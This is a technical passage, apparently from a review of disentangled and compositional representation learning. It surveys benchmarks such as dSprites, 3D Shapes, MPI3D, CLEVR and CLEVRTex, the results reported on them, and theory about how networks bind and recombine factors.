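Other proofs make their assumption about the renderer. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) assumes that no two factors affect exactly the same set of observed variables. If position affects one set and colour another, rotating the code mixes the two factors, so each coordinate affects both sets. The unmixed code therefore has the fewest dependencies. *DSReg* proves that searching for this code recovers each factor up to its sign and order, if an earlier stage of training has recovered the factors up to a rotation and no dependencies cancel out. The raw pixels of dSprites probably don't meet the assumption about observed variables. A sprite can appear almost anywhere, so position, size and orientation can all change nearly the same pixels.

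*Beyond Uniform Local Isometry and Topology* (Gupta, Gao and Tolooshams, 2026) shows that a popular geometric assumption fails even for a simple coloured shape of size s. The assumption is that equal steps in different factors change the image by equal amounts, once suitable units have been chosen. Changing the hue alters every pixel of the shape, so its effect on the image is proportional to s, the square root of the area. Changing the size alters only a thin band at the edge, so its effect is proportional to √s. The ratio of the two effects therefore depends on the shape's size, and no fixed choice of units can remove this dependence.

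So a network can separate factors without labels, but every guarantee that it will do so depends on an assumption. Researchers can rarely check whether the assumption holds for photographs, but they can for a rendered dataset because they know the renderer.

### Which factor a network picks when several would do

When the training data don't determine which factors a network learns, the result depends on the network's own tendencies. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) measured these tendencies in networks trained with class labels, in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*. They coloured the dSprites shapes and built a training set with three classes in which colour, shape, size and orientation were perfectly correlated. For example, every image in one class might be a small red heart within one range of orientations. A network could therefore get every training label right by using any one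 of the four factors. They then tested the network on all the other combinations, such as a large red square, to see which factor it relied on.

All three types of network relied mainly on colour. A plain feedforward network and a vision transformer scored near 100% when the correct answer was the class of the colour, and near the chance level of 33% for the other factors. ResNet-20, a small convolutional network, also made some use of size, shape and orientation, in that order. The ranking held across ten random starts. When colour was left out, the networks relied mainly on size.

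Scimeca and colleagues explain the ranking by simplicity. They looked for the smallest ResNet-20 that could memorise the labels for each factor with under 1% error. Colour needed about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600 and shape 17,600, while for orientation even 273,000 were not enough. Simple functions take up much more of the space of possible weights, so training is more likely to end at one. The middle of the ranking is less certain than its ends, because when they started training near networks that already relied on a given factor, reliance on shape persisted more than reliance on size.

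The values Scimeca and colleagues chose may also have affected the ranking. White, red, green and blue are about as different as colours can be, whereas the largest shape is only twice the size of the smallest. Colour might well have ranked lower if they had used three similar shades of red. Orientation may also have been difficult partly because of its labels. They sensibly gave the same label to squares that look alike, but this means a square turned by 100° is labelled 10° while a heart turned by 100° is labelled 100°. A network therefore has to recognise the shape before it can name the orientation. Still, the gap between colour and the other factors is so large that I would not expect these details to account for it.

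### Scoring newer methods against known factors

Orientation was still hard to separate from other factors in 2026. Gupta and colleagues trained a β-VAE on all of dSprites and got high overall scores, but the scores dropped substantially when they evaluated the same latent code on certain pairs of factors. For orientation and size, one score was undefined because only one coordinate was active, so orientation had no coordinate of its own, which averaging over factors had hidden.

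They found something similar for hue, which is circular, on their own dataset. No single β-VAE coordinate covered the whole circle, and the best one captured 67% of the information about hue, compared with 89% for their method, FactoMap. β-VAE did better on size, with 87% compared with 78%. FactoMap learns without labels, but they give it the shape of the factor space in advance, including that hue is circular, so its advantage on hue again comes from an assumption.

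Much of the interest in separating factors has since moved to sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a frozen network's features as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero for any one image. Researchers hope that each number, or unit, stands for one concept. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, tested whether this holds for features from CLIP and DINOv2.

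They first compared the images that activate a unit with the images that have a given attribute, such as a striped belly on a bird. One concept is often spread over several units, so they added units to the match one by one until the fit stopped improving. A longer list is more likely to match by chance, so they subtracted the score of a sparse autoencoder with random weights. Then they used pairs of synthetic images that differ in one attribute. If the belly changes from solid to striped, the units matched to "striped" should switch on and those matched to "solid" should switch off.

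Of all the measures they evaluated, only these two reliably distinguished trained sparse autoencoders from untrained ones. Longer lists scored better on matching the annotations but tended to score worse on responding accurately when an attribute changed. A unit can match an attribute by responding to something that occurs with it in the images, much as a network can recognise a cow by its pasture, and only the paired images reveal this. However, the attributes come from human annotators rather than a renderer's inputs, so the images in a pair may also differ in ways that nobody recorded.

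## 3D Shapes, MPI3D and combinations a network has not seen

Researchers want networks to encode factors separately partly in the hope that the networks could then recombine them. A network that encodes colour and shape separately should be able to handle a purple cube after seeing only purple spheres and red cubes. To test this, researchers train a network on some combinations of factor values and test it on the others, mostly using dSprites and two 3D datasets, 3D Shapes and MPI3D.

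### 3D Shapes and FactorVAE

Burgess and Kim built 3D Shapes in 2018 for the paper *Disentangling by Factorising* (Kim and Mnih, 2018). Each image is 64 × 64 pixels and shows one object in a simple room. The floor, the wall and the object each take 10 hues, and there are 8 sizes, 4 shapes and 15 orientations between −30° and 30° (*Towards an Improved Metric for Evaluating Disentangled Representations*, 2024). Every combination occurs once, which makes 10 × 10 × 10 × 8 × 4 × 15 = 480,000 images. The orientation is the camera's, so the walls shift in the picture and show the angle even when the object is a sphere.

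The paper's method, FactorVAE, penalizes the total correlation between the coordinates of the code, as β-TCVAE does, but estimates it with a second network. This network learns to distinguish real codes from fake ones whose coordinates come from different images. If the coordinates are independent, real and fake codes have the same distribution, and the second network does no better than chance. On 3D Shapes, FactorVAE's best average disentanglement score was similar to β-VAE's, and its reconstruction error was slightly lower (3,515 against 3,570). The dataset is still in use, for example in *Structured Coupling for Flow Matching* (2026).

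### A robot arm in renders and photographs

*On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World* (Gondal, Wüthrich and colleagues, 2019) describes MPI3D, a dataset of photographs of a robot arm inside a closed black cage. The arm holds a 3D-printed object, which comes in 6 shapes, 6 colours and 2 sizes. Three cameras at different heights photograph it against 3 background colours, while each of the arm's two joints moves through 40 positions. This gives 6 × 6 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 40 × 40 = 1,036,800 photographs. The objects are symmetric, but their axes of symmetry never line up with a joint's axis, so every movement of the arm shows in the image.

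MPI3D also includes two rendered versions of the whole set. The realistic version uses the rig's design files and is almost indistinguishable from the photographs, while the toy version is deliberately crude. All three versions have the same factors, so any difference in results between them must come from how the images look.

Gondal and colleagues trained 270 models, using six unsupervised methods with five settings and three seeds on each version of the dataset. The models trained on renders did poorly at encoding photographs. *Weakly Supervised Disentangled Generative Causal Representation Learning* (2020) reports Kim and Mnih's disentanglement score for transfer from photographs to realistic renders and the reverse. β-TCVAE scored 0.58 when trained and tested on the same kind of image, and 0.34 to 0.36 when trained on one kind and tested on the other. The paper's own method, which uses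 some labels, fell from about 0.96 to 0.49 in one direction and 0.56 in the other.

The realism of the renders affected which factors transferred. A FactorVAE trained on toy renders failed completely to reconstruct the photographs. One trained on realistic renders almost always got the background, the arm's pose and the camera height right, but often drew the wrong object. Background and camera height change many more pixels than the object does, so a model trained to minimise pixel error reduces it more by learning them.

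Renders were more useful for choosing a method and its settings. Gondal and colleagues took the configuration that scored best on renders and compared it, on photographs, with a randomly chosen one. The best-scoring configuration won 72% of the time when chosen on realistic renders and 78% when chosen on toy renders. This small difference may be due to chance, since there were only three seeds per setting. In a similar test across different datasets, Locatello and colleagues barely beat chance, so it probably helped that all versions of MPI3D show the same scene.

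### Removing cells from the grid

Because these datasets contain every combination, a researcher can choose which ones to remove from training. The removed images then serve as the test set, and they differ from the training images only in their factor values. With photographs from the internet, nobody can be sure that a network has never seen a particular combination. CLEVR, a set of rendered scenes with several objects, comes with a split that holds out some combinations.

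Suppose a dataset has three shapes in five shades of blue, numbered from light to dark:

| | Shade 1 | Shade 2 | Shade 3 | Shade 4 | Shade 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | training | interpolation | training | training | extrapolation |
| Cylinder | training | interpolation | training | training | extrapolation |
| Sphere | training | interpolation | training | held-out combination | extrapolation |

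Shade 2 never occurs in training but lies between two shades that do, so a network must interpolate to handle it. Shade 5 lies outside the range of shades in training, so the network must extrapolate. The sphere in shade 4 is a held-out combination, because training includes spheres in other shades and other shapes in shade 4 but never the two together.

With more factors, some held-out combinations can be easier than others. If floor colour and size also vary, one could remove every sphere in shade 4 from the training set, or only the small ones on a green floor. In the second case, the network still trains on slightly larger spheres in shade 4 on a green floor, so it may succeed because the images are so similar, without recombining factors.

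### Disentangled models fail in the same places

Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, tested whether models can reconstruct images of combinations that were missing from training. They used an ordinary VAE, β-VAEs and FactorVAEs with several penalty strengths, so the codes ranged from mixed to well separated. They also trained a decoder on its own with the true factor values as input, which is equivalent to a perfectly disentangled code. In separate experiments, they removed:

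- **One small block of combinations.** On dSprites, they divided each of the five factors into three parts, which gives 3⁵ = 243 blocks. The block they removed contained ellipses in one corner of the image, within a certain range of sizes and rotations.
- **Every image with a certain pair of values.** On dSprites, these were all squares in the right half of the image. On 3D Shapes, they were all oblong objects with hues from cyan to magenta.
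- **Every image beyond a threshold on one factor.** On dSprites, these were all shapes in the right half of the image. On 3D Shapes, they were all floors in the upper half of the hue range.

All the models could reconstruct the small block, but none could reliably reconstruct the other two cases. Disentanglement affected only how they failed. For a square on the right, models with mixed codes tended to draw a blob in the correct place, while models with separated codes drew a different shape they had seen there. The decoder given the true factor values had a lower overall error but still got the missing combinations wrong.

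The models' occasional successes suggest that they relied on similarity to training examples. They reconstructed cyan oblongs better than magenta ones, and cyan is close to green, a colour in which oblongs appeared in the training data.

Reconstruction may not require a model to recombine factors, so Montero and colleagues designed a task that does. The model receives two dSprites images and the name of a factor, and has to draw the first image with that factor's value taken from the second. They measured error as the negative log-probability of the correct image. With one small block missing from training, the error was 37 on training images and 14 on test images. With a pair missing, it was 50 on training images and 346 on test images, and with unseen positions, 32 and more than 19,000. The codes separated the factors fairly well in all three cases, with disentanglement scores of 0.71 to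 0.96.

They report similar failures on dSprites after removing squares turned by more than 90° from the training set. This is puzzling because a square turned by 100° looks the same as one turned by 10°, so nearly identical images remained. A model that receives only the image should have had no difficulty with the removed squares.

*Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) points out that Montero and colleagues tested only unsupervised models and models that encode each object separately, even in their later work. Also, a bad reconstruction doesn't show whether the encoder represented the image incorrectly or the decoder failed to render it.

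### Predicting factor values outside the training set

In *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (2021), Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues avoided the second problem by having networks predict factor values instead of producing images. They trained over 2,000 models with 17 approaches. Four approaches were disentanglement methods, for which a small network was trained to predict the factor values from the frozen code. Ten trained networks directly on the labels, and three used networks pretrained on ImageNet photographs.

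The networks trained on about 30% of each dataset and were tested on the rest. A random split served as a baseline. The composition split held out combinations of values from training, the interpolation split left out some values within each range, and the extrapolation split left out the top of each range. In dSprites, for example, horizontal positions run from 0 to 31, and the extrapolation split kept 25 to 31 for testing.

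The table gives R² for three of the approaches, with photographs for MPI3D:

| Dataset | Network | Random | Composition | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D Shapes | β-VAE | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.34 |
| 3D Shapes | ResNet-50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| 3D Shapes | ResNet-50, pretrained | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.46 |
| MPI3D | β-VAE | 0.79 | −0.06 | 0.11 | −0.10 |
| MPI3D | ResNet-50 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
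| MPI3D | ResNet-50, pretrained | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.54 |

Predicting factors on 3D Shapes is easy except for extrapolation. On MPI3D, no approach scored above 0.49 on composition. Schott and colleagues got broadly similar results on MPI3D's toy renders, so the use of photographs doesn't explain the low scores. But pretraining raised ResNet-50's extrapolation score only on the photographs. On the toy renders, pretraining lowered it from 0.15 to 0.11.

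Schott and colleagues suggest that 3D Shapes is easier because the floor, wall and object are always in about the same place, so a network can read each colour from a fixed spot. In MPI3D, the network has to find the tip of the arm first. This fits with later work by Montero and colleagues. According to *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026), that work found that disentangled models fail to recombine factors that interact.

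The composition splits also differ in difficulty. On 3D Shapes, an image is in the test set only if four factors (the three hues and the orientation) all differ from their first value. Any three of those values occur together in training, in images where the fourth factor has its first value. On MPI3D, the split involves only the two joints. Every training image has at least one joint in the first 6 of its 40 positions, so 72% of the pairs of joint positions never occur in training. This is much closer to the missing pairs on which the models of Montero and colleagues failed, whereas the 3D Shapes split resembles their easy case. The two studies' results on 3D Shapes are therefore compatible.

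**What the networks predict instead.** When only one factor was outside the training range, most networks still predicted the other factors almost as well as on the random split. For the unseen factor, they predicted values within the range they had seen. Schott and colleagues measured this with the ratio

r = |prediction − mean| / |true value − mean|

where the mean is the factor's average. For example, if the mean position is 12, the true position is 30 and the network predicts 22, then r = 10/18 ≈ 0.56. Nearly all ratios were below 1, so the predictions were too close to the mean. Different networks also made similar errors.

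The labels may explain part of this for colour. Hue is circular, and the two hues that 3D Shapes' extrapolation split keeps for testing lie between violet and red on the colour wheel. Red has the lowest label, so a network that correctly places the new hues between violet and red could predict a number near the middle of the range. This affects three of the five factors in that split. But positions in dSprites and joint angles in MPI3D don't wrap around, and the networks failed on those datasets too.

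Among the four disentanglement methods, R² tended to be higher when the codes were better separated (a correlation of 0.63), but these methods generally did worse than networks trained directly on labels. When Schott and colleagues gave the small readout network the true factor values instead of a learned code, it scored at least 0.99 on every split, including extrapolation. The weak point was therefore the encoders, which failed to produce a correct code for images outside the training set.

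### What a network would need to succeed

Uselis and colleagues approach the problem from the other direction, and prove what a network's features must look like if it does handle unseen combinations. Their theorem is about k factors with two values each. A fixed encoder turns the image of a combination c = (c₁, …, c_k) into features h(c). For each factor, gradient descent with the cross-entropy loss trains a linear classifier on some of the combinations. The theorem holds for either of two families of training sets:

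- all sets of 2^(k−1) + 1 combinations, which is just over half the grid
- all sets of k + 1 combinations, consisting of one combination and the k that differ from it in a single factor

They assume three conditions. Divisibility means that the classifiers can assign some region of the feature space to every combination. Transferability means that, after training on any set in the family, they classify every combination correctly. Stability means that their predicted probabilities are the same whichever of these sets they were trained on. The features then have the form

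h(c) = u₁(c₁) + u₂(c₂) + … + u_k(c_k)

and the difference uᵢ(1) − uᵢ(0) is perpendicular to uⱼ(1) − uⱼ(0) for any two different factors i and j. Changing a factor therefore always shifts the features by the same vector, apart from its sign, and different factors shift them at right angles. In Aubry and Russell's variance split, such features would have no residual. With two factors, the four combinations form a rectangle.

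The proof is easiest to follow for the sets of k + 1 combinations:

1. When a linear classifier can separate the classes, gradient descent converges to the direction of the separator with the widest margin. One can scale this separator so that the nearest points of the two classes score +1 and −1.
2. In each training set, only one combination has the other value of factor i. It is alone in its class, so it must lie exactly on the margin.
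3. Every combination is the lone example in some training set, and by stability the classifier is the same for all of them. Every combination therefore scores exactly +1 or −1 for factor i, regardless of its other factors.
4. The classifier's weights wᵢ point along the shortest line between the lone example and the other class. Comparing two neighbouring training sets shows that this line ends at the combination that differs only in factor i. Flipping factor i therefore always shifts the features along wᵢ by the same amount.
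5. Flipping another factor j doesn't change the score for factor i, so its shift is perpendicular to wᵢ.

They also prove the converse, that features of this form are sufficient for generalization in the same setting. They show separately that the features need at least k dimensions. For example, three straight lines divide a plane into at most 7 regions, so linear classifiers on two-dimensional features can't distinguish all 8 combinations of three binary factors.

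Stability is the most demanding assumption, and Uselis and colleagues call it an idealization. Without it, a network can classify every unseen combination correctly even if the directions for different factors are not perpendicular. Suppose a light cube has features (0, 0), a light sphere (3, 0), a dark cube (1, 3) and a dark sphere (4, 3). The effects of shape and shade are additive but not perpendicular. Widest-margin classifiers trained on any three of these points still classify the fourth correctly for both factors. However, the boundary between cubes and spheres is vertical if the dark cube is missing and slanted if the dark sphere is missing, which violates stability. The theorem requires perpendicular directions only if the predicted probabilities must also stay the same whichever training set is used.

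### How close current encoders come

Uselis and colleagues tested pretrained encoders from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families on dSprites, MPI3D and PUG-Animal, a dataset of rendered animals from Bordes and colleagues. They trained linear probes on 10% of the combinations and tested them on another 10%. On all three datasets, encoders whose features were closer to a sum of separate parts did better on unseen combinations, and an untrained network did worst. The pattern held when they trained on anywhere from 0.1% to 99.9% of the combinations.

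The encoders nearly meet the theorem's requirement of perpendicular directions, but sums of separate parts explain only about half of the variance, and the theorem requires them to explain all of it. The correlation with accuracy doesn't prove that this structure causes generalization, since a better encoder might have both for another reason.

These positive results come from an easier test than the earlier failures. Only the probe was limited to 10% of the combinations, and nobody controlled what the encoders saw in training. A random 10% also includes most pairs of values, unlike the sets from which Montero and colleagues removed a pair entirely.

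The theorem's converse is about reading factors from features, so it doesn't conflict with the finding that a decoder failed even with the true factor values, which do add up and point in perpendicular directions. That decoder had to generate an image from factors. The check by Schott and colleagues tested reading, and the true values were enough for that.

The theorem's condition is also weaker than disentanglement, since each factor needs its own direction but not its own coordinate. The code (z₁ + z₂, z₁ − z₂) satisfies the condition, because changing z₁ shifts the code along (1, 1) and changing z₂ shifts it along (1, −1). Its mutual information gap is still 0. Disentanglement scores that expect one factor per coordinate can therefore fail to detect the structure the theorem requires, which may be one reason Montero and colleagues found no link between disentanglement and generalization.

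The studies still disagree on whether networks that separate factors better also generalize better. Montero and colleagues found no relation, while Schott and colleagues and Uselis and colleagues found a positive one, using different models and measures. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* describes the question as open. The theorem doesn't address extrapolation, because it covers only factor values that occur in training.

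## CLEVR and scenes with several objects

The datasets described so far mostly show one object per image. In scenes with several objects, a network also has to represent which colour belongs to which shape, a problem researchers call binding. For example, a red cube next to a blue sphere has the same colours and shapes as a blue cube next to a red sphere.

Much of the research on scenes with several objects uses CLEVR, a set of 100,000 rendered scenes with almost a million questions about them. Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues (2016) presented it as a test of visual question answering, in which a network answers a question about an image. When the images are photographs, networks can often guess the answer without looking. For example, people tend to ask "What covers the ground?" about pictures with snow, so "snow" is a good guess.

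### From a scene to an answer

CLEVR's objects come in 3 shapes (cube, sphere, cylinder), 2 sizes, 2 materials (shiny metal and matte rubber) and 8 colours, which makes 96 kinds. A scene graph lists the objects in a scene with their properties and positions, and records which objects are left of, right of, in front of or behind which others. *CLEVR Image Generation*, the guide to the rendering code, describes how the program makes a scene in Blender, a free 3D graphics package:

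1. It loads a base scene with a ground plane, a camera and lights, and shifts the camera and lights slightly at random.
2. It picks a number of objects from 3 to 10 and places them one by one, each with random properties and a random position.
3. It rejects a position that is too close to another object, or nearly level with one from left to right or from front to back. After too many failures it deletes all the objects and starts again.
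4. It renders a quick version without lighting, in which every object has its own flat colour, and counts the pixels of each colour. Every object must have at least 100 visible pixels in the 320 × 240 image.
5. It renders the final image and saves the scene's record.

Step 3 is included because "left of" is ambiguous when neither object is clearly further left. The program always defines these relations exactly. For example, one object is behind another if it lies further along the camera's viewing direction, measured along the ground, however far apart the two are sideways. People use these words more loosely, so the labels again depend on a convention.

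The paper's supplement works through a scene with three objects. This is the part of its record that matters here:

| Object | Shape | Colour | Objects behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (small, at the front) | cube | brown | B, C |
| B | cylinder | grey | C |
| C (large, at the back) | cube | brown | none |

Every question comes with a program that computes the answer from the scene graph. For "What color is the cube behind the cylinder?" the program is a chain of seven functions, each applied to the result of the one before:

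1. *scene* returns all the objects: A, B and C.
2. *filter_shape* keeps the cylinders, which leaves B.
3. *unique* checks that exactly one object is left.
4. *relate* returns everything behind B, which is C.
5. *filter_shape* keeps the cubes, so C stays.
6. *unique* checks again that there is only one.
7. *query_color* returns the colour of C, brown.

### Removing answers that can be guessed

The question generator uses 90 question families. Each family has one program template and about four ways of wording it, with blanks for properties such as colour. The generator fills in the blanks, runs the program on a scene and discards questions that are ambiguous or contain unnecessary detail. For example, "the cube behind the cylinder" is ambiguous if several cubes are behind the cylinder, and mentioning the cylinder is unnecessary if the scene has only one cube.

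The generator also evens out the answers within each family by rejecting questions whose answers are already too common. To check whether this worked, Johnson and colleagues trained a network on the questions alone. On questions about an object's attributes, it scored close to chance, which is 50% for size (2 options), 12.5% for colour (8 options), 50% for material (2 options) and 33% for shape (3 options).

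The balancing worked less well elsewhere. The network without images correctly answered about 60% of the yes-or-no questions about whether an object exists. This is probably because a longer description, such as "large red cube" instead of "red cube", fits fewer objects, so the answer is more often "no". Counts are also hard to balance because a scene has at most ten objects and most descriptions fit only a few. The network without images is therefore the right baseline for these questions, rather than the nominal chance level.

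Some scenes also allow a shortcut to the answer. Both cubes in the example are brown, so a network can answer correctly without finding the cylinder. To measure the effect of such shortcuts, Johnson and colleagues removed functions from each question's program for as long as the answer stayed the same. The example needs only four of its seven functions, which correspond to the question "What color is the cube?" On questions about an object's properties, accuracy was lower when the shortened program was longer, but it was unrelated to the length of the original program.

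### What the first networks got wrong

Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues (2017) retrained several of the earlier networks for a follow-up paper, *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning*. The table gives their results as percentages, with plain averages where a row combines several question types. The "image" network receives the features of every place in a 14 × 14 grid, joined into one long vector. The "attention" network learns to weight the places according to the question. The human scores are based on the majority answers of three crowd workers on 5,500 questions.

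The last column is for *FiLM*, which Perez, Strub and colleagues (2017) published within a year of CLEVR. Their network uses the question to compute a multiplier γ and an offset β for each feature map F in its image layers, and replaces F with γF + β.

| Question type | Question only | Image | Attention | Humans | FiLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a property | 37 | 49 | 88 | 95 | 99 |
| Does it exist? | 62 | 68 | 68 | 97 | 99 |
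| Count | 43 | 48 | 58 | 87 | 94 |
| Compare two counts | 69 | 69 | 67 | 86 | 97 |
| Compare a property of two objects | 51 | 55 | 52 | 96 | 99 |
| All questions | 47 | 54 | 70 | 93 | 98 |

The attention network could name the properties of an object but could not compare two objects. It named sizes correctly 90% of the time but scored only 52% on comparing sizes, where guessing gives 50%. If its errors were independent, comparing its own answers for the two objects would have been right 82% of the time, since two errors cancel out when there are only two sizes. Johnson and colleagues originally attributed the failure to the network having no short-term memory for the first object while it looked at the second.

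The follow-up paper makes that explanation less convincing. Replacing the attention network's final linear layer with a small nonlinear network raised its accuracy at comparing properties from 52% to 71%. Whether two values match is not a linear function of the values, so at least part of the problem lay in the final layer and not in memory.

Counting has a similar complication. In the original paper, the image network counted no better than the network without images. Johnson and colleagues took this to mean that standard image features contain little information about the number of objects. But that network received features averaged over the whole image, and averaging may have removed the information. The retrained version in the table kept separate features for each location and counted slightly better than the network without images. The attention network did better than both, but its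 accuracy of 58% is still poor.

The networks also seem to have answered questions without reasoning about relative position. A network can often find "the purple cube in front of the yellow metal sphere" by looking for a purple cube in the lower half of the image. Once Johnson and colleagues excluded questions that allowed this shortcut, the attention network did significantly worse at naming properties. On questions about existence, no network did better than always giving the most common answer would.

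CLEVR's original questions no longer challenge current models. Perez and colleagues reported in 2017 that FiLM exceeded human accuracy on every type of question. FiLM was much less accurate on other questions about the same images. It scored 57% on questions that crowd workers wrote to be hard for "a smart robot", and 76% after further training on such questions.

### Swapping the colours of cubes and cylinders

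CLEVR has a second version, CoGenT (Compositional Generalization Test), that holds out combinations of shape and colour. In Condition A, cubes are grey, blue, brown or yellow, and cylinders are red, green, purple or cyan. In Condition B, the two shapes swap colours. Spheres can be any of the eight colours in both conditions. Training on A therefore covers 16 of the 24 shape-colour pairs, and B tests the other 8 along with the spheres.

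The attention network's accuracy on the colour of cubes and cylinders fell from 85% in Condition A to 51% in Condition B. Its accuracy on the colour of spheres stayed about the same, so the new pairs of shape and colour caused the drop. Its accuracy on the material of cubes and cylinders fell only from 90% to 81%, which makes sense because metal and rubber occur with every shape and every colour in Condition A.

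In Condition A, a red object that isn't a sphere must be a cylinder, so a network can use colour to tell cylinders from cubes without making any training errors. It can also confuse the words for them. Johnson and colleagues point out in the follow-up that training without red cubes doesn't require a network to learn that "red" refers to the colour and not the shape. Their own network translates the question into a program, then assembles itself from small networks, one for each function in the program. It did no better than the attention network on questions about shape or colour in Condition B, so having separate modules for filtering by shape and by colour evidently doesn't guarantee that a network learns the two properties separately.

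The table gives overall accuracy in both conditions, before and after further training on 30,000 questions from Condition B:

| Network | A | B | A, after training on B | B, after training on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, nonlinear last step | 80.3 | 68.7 | 75.7 | 75.8 |
| Program-based | 96.6 | 73.7 | 76.1 | 92.7 |
| FiLM | 98.3 | 75.6 | 80.8 | 96.9 |

The two stronger networks learned the new pairs quickly but lost much of their accuracy on the old ones. They seem to have replaced one association between shape and colour with the opposite one. Johnson and colleagues expect that training on both conditions together would reduce this drop in accuracy, but then the test would contain no new pairs.

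Perez and colleagues found that FiLM had separated the two factors to some extent. It learned that cubes are never cyan, so it did badly on "How many cyan cubes are there?" They computed the multipliers and offsets for three other questions and combined them:

cyan spheres + brown cubes − brown spheres

With these values, the network counted cyan cubes correctly. This method applied to a third of the questions in Condition B and raised accuracy on them from 71.5% to 80.7%. The weights of the image layers hadn't changed, so part of the original error came from how the network translated the question into multipliers and offsets.

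### One slot per object

A direct way to keep the properties of different objects apart is to give each object its own vector. In *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*, Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020) call these vectors slots. Their network learns to fill them from images without labels:

1. A convolutional network turns the image into feature vectors xᵢ, one for each location.
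2. The program draws K slots sⱼ at random from one learned Gaussian, so no slot is reserved for a particular kind of object.
3. For every location and slot it computes a match Mᵢⱼ = k(xᵢ) · q(sⱼ) / √D, where k and q are learned linear maps to D dimensions. It converts the matches into shares: aᵢⱼ = exp(Mᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(Mᵢₗ).
4. A small recurrent network updates each slot using a weighted average of the features, with the slot's shares as weights. Steps 3 and 4 run three times.
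5. A decoder draws an image and a mask from each slot separately. The masks determine how much each slot contributes to each pixel of the final reconstruction, and training reduces the reconstruction's squared error.

The sum in step 3 runs over the slots, so each location's shares add up to 1, and one slot's share can grow only if another's shrinks. If a location matches two slots with values of 2 and 0, the shares are 88% and 12%. This competition tends to give each slot its own region, but the method doesn't require that region to be an object.

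CLEVR makes it possible to check, because the renderer can supply the exact mask of every object. The usual score is the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which compares two ways of grouping the same pixels:

ARI = (n − E) / (M − E)

Here n is the number of pixel pairs that both groupings place in the same group, E is the number expected by chance, and M is the number of pairs that a grouping places in the same group, averaged over the two groupings. Identical groupings score 1 and random ones about 0. Slot attention scored 98.8% on CLEVR scenes with up to six objects and 98.5% on greyscale versions of them, so it didn't need hue to find the objects, although the objects still differed in brightness.

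A good mask shows which pixels a slot covers, but not whether the slot encodes the object's properties. Locatello and colleagues therefore also trained a version to predict each object's position, shape, size, colour and material from its slot. A prediction counted only if it got the shape, size, colour and material of the same object right, so this tests binding. The network matched or beat the previous best method. Its attention also separated the objects fairly well, with an ARI of 78%, although the network was trained without masks.

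### Textured objects

Near-perfect scores on plain coloured objects don't show whether the network finds objects or patches of uniform colour. Locatello and colleagues expected textures to cause trouble. To test this, Karazija, Laina and Rupprecht (2021) built *ClevrTex*, usually written CLEVRTex, with 50,000 scenes of 3 to 10 objects. They covered the objects and the background with 60 materials such as brickwork, fabric and forest floor, added a monkey's head as a fourth shape, and deformed the surfaces to suit each material.

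Slot attention's ARI fell from 95.9% on CLEVR to 62.4% on CLEVRTex. SPAIR, which looks for objects in small patches of the image, had the best overall segmentation on CLEVR but found no objects on CLEVRTex. Most methods that could still segment the textured scenes did so by grouping regions of similar colour.

The texture on the objects seems to be a larger problem than the texture on the background, because slot attention recovered to about 90% on a variant of the dataset with plain objects on textured backgrounds. The published figures for textured objects on a plain background are identical for slot attention and SPAIR, probably because of a copying error. Another method, IODINE, scored 54% on that variant and 75% on the one with plain objects, which also suggests that object texture is the larger problem, though some other methods show the opposite. New shapes and materials lowered slot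 attention's score only from 62.4% to 58.5%, so unfamiliar textures were not much harder than familiar ones.

Even on CLEVR, a model can also have a high ARI while separating objects poorly from the background, because researchers usually compute ARI only on pixels that belong to objects. Karazija and colleagues prefer the mean intersection over union. They match each predicted mask to a true one, divide the overlap by the total area the two masks cover, and average over all objects and the background. Suppose an object covers 100 pixels and its slot covers these and 200 pixels of background. The extra pixels don't affect the ARI, but the intersection over union is 100/300, or 33%. On CLEVR, slot attention separated objects from each other much better than from the background, with an ARI of 95.9% but a mean intersection over union of only 37%, and large differences between training runs.

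GNM had the best overlap score on CLEVRTex but one of the largest reconstruction errors, so reproducing every detail of a texture may be the wrong goal for finding objects. *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) describes a later method, DINOSAUR, whose slots reconstruct an image's features from a pretrained DINO network instead of its pixels. *FORLA* (2025) notes that recent slot methods for complex images generally do this. The slots then benefit from whatever DINO has already learned about objects, so their success is weaker evidence that reconstruction alone can discover objects.

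### How current networks bind properties

Most current vision networks have no slots, and binding is still difficult for them. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) reports that vision models and vision-language models are noticeably worse at identifying objects and their properties when the objects are crowded or share properties.

The difficulty is easy to see for networks such as CLIP, which turn a whole image or caption into one vector. The previous section described a theorem in which features are a sum of parts, one for each factor. That works for one object, but with two objects the sum loses the binding between each object's color and its shape. Suppose red, blue, cube and sphere contribute 1, 2, 3 and 5. A red cube and a blue sphere give 1 + 3 + 2 + 5 = 11, and so do a blue cube and a red sphere.

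CLIP does behave as if it had only such a list. It recognises that an image contains something red and something square, but often can't match the image to the caption that pairs colours and shapes correctly. Yet a probe trained on the image vectors alone can recover the objects. Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) study this in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, using CLEVR and other scenes with two objects. They estimated a vector for each kind of object, such as "red cube", by averaging CLIP's output over all scenes that contain it. The sum of the two objects' vectors explained 78% of the variance on CLEVR, and 83% when they estimated separate vectors for each of the two places in the scene's description.

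They could also edit a scene by subtracting the vector for one object and adding the vector for another. A probe classified the result as the new scene 98% of the time. So CLIP's image vectors contain whole objects, and the binding between colour and shape survives because the vector for "red cube" isn't just the sum of vectors for "red" and "cube". In Aubry and Russell's variance split, this binding is in the residual, unless the parts for colour and shape also depend on where the object is.

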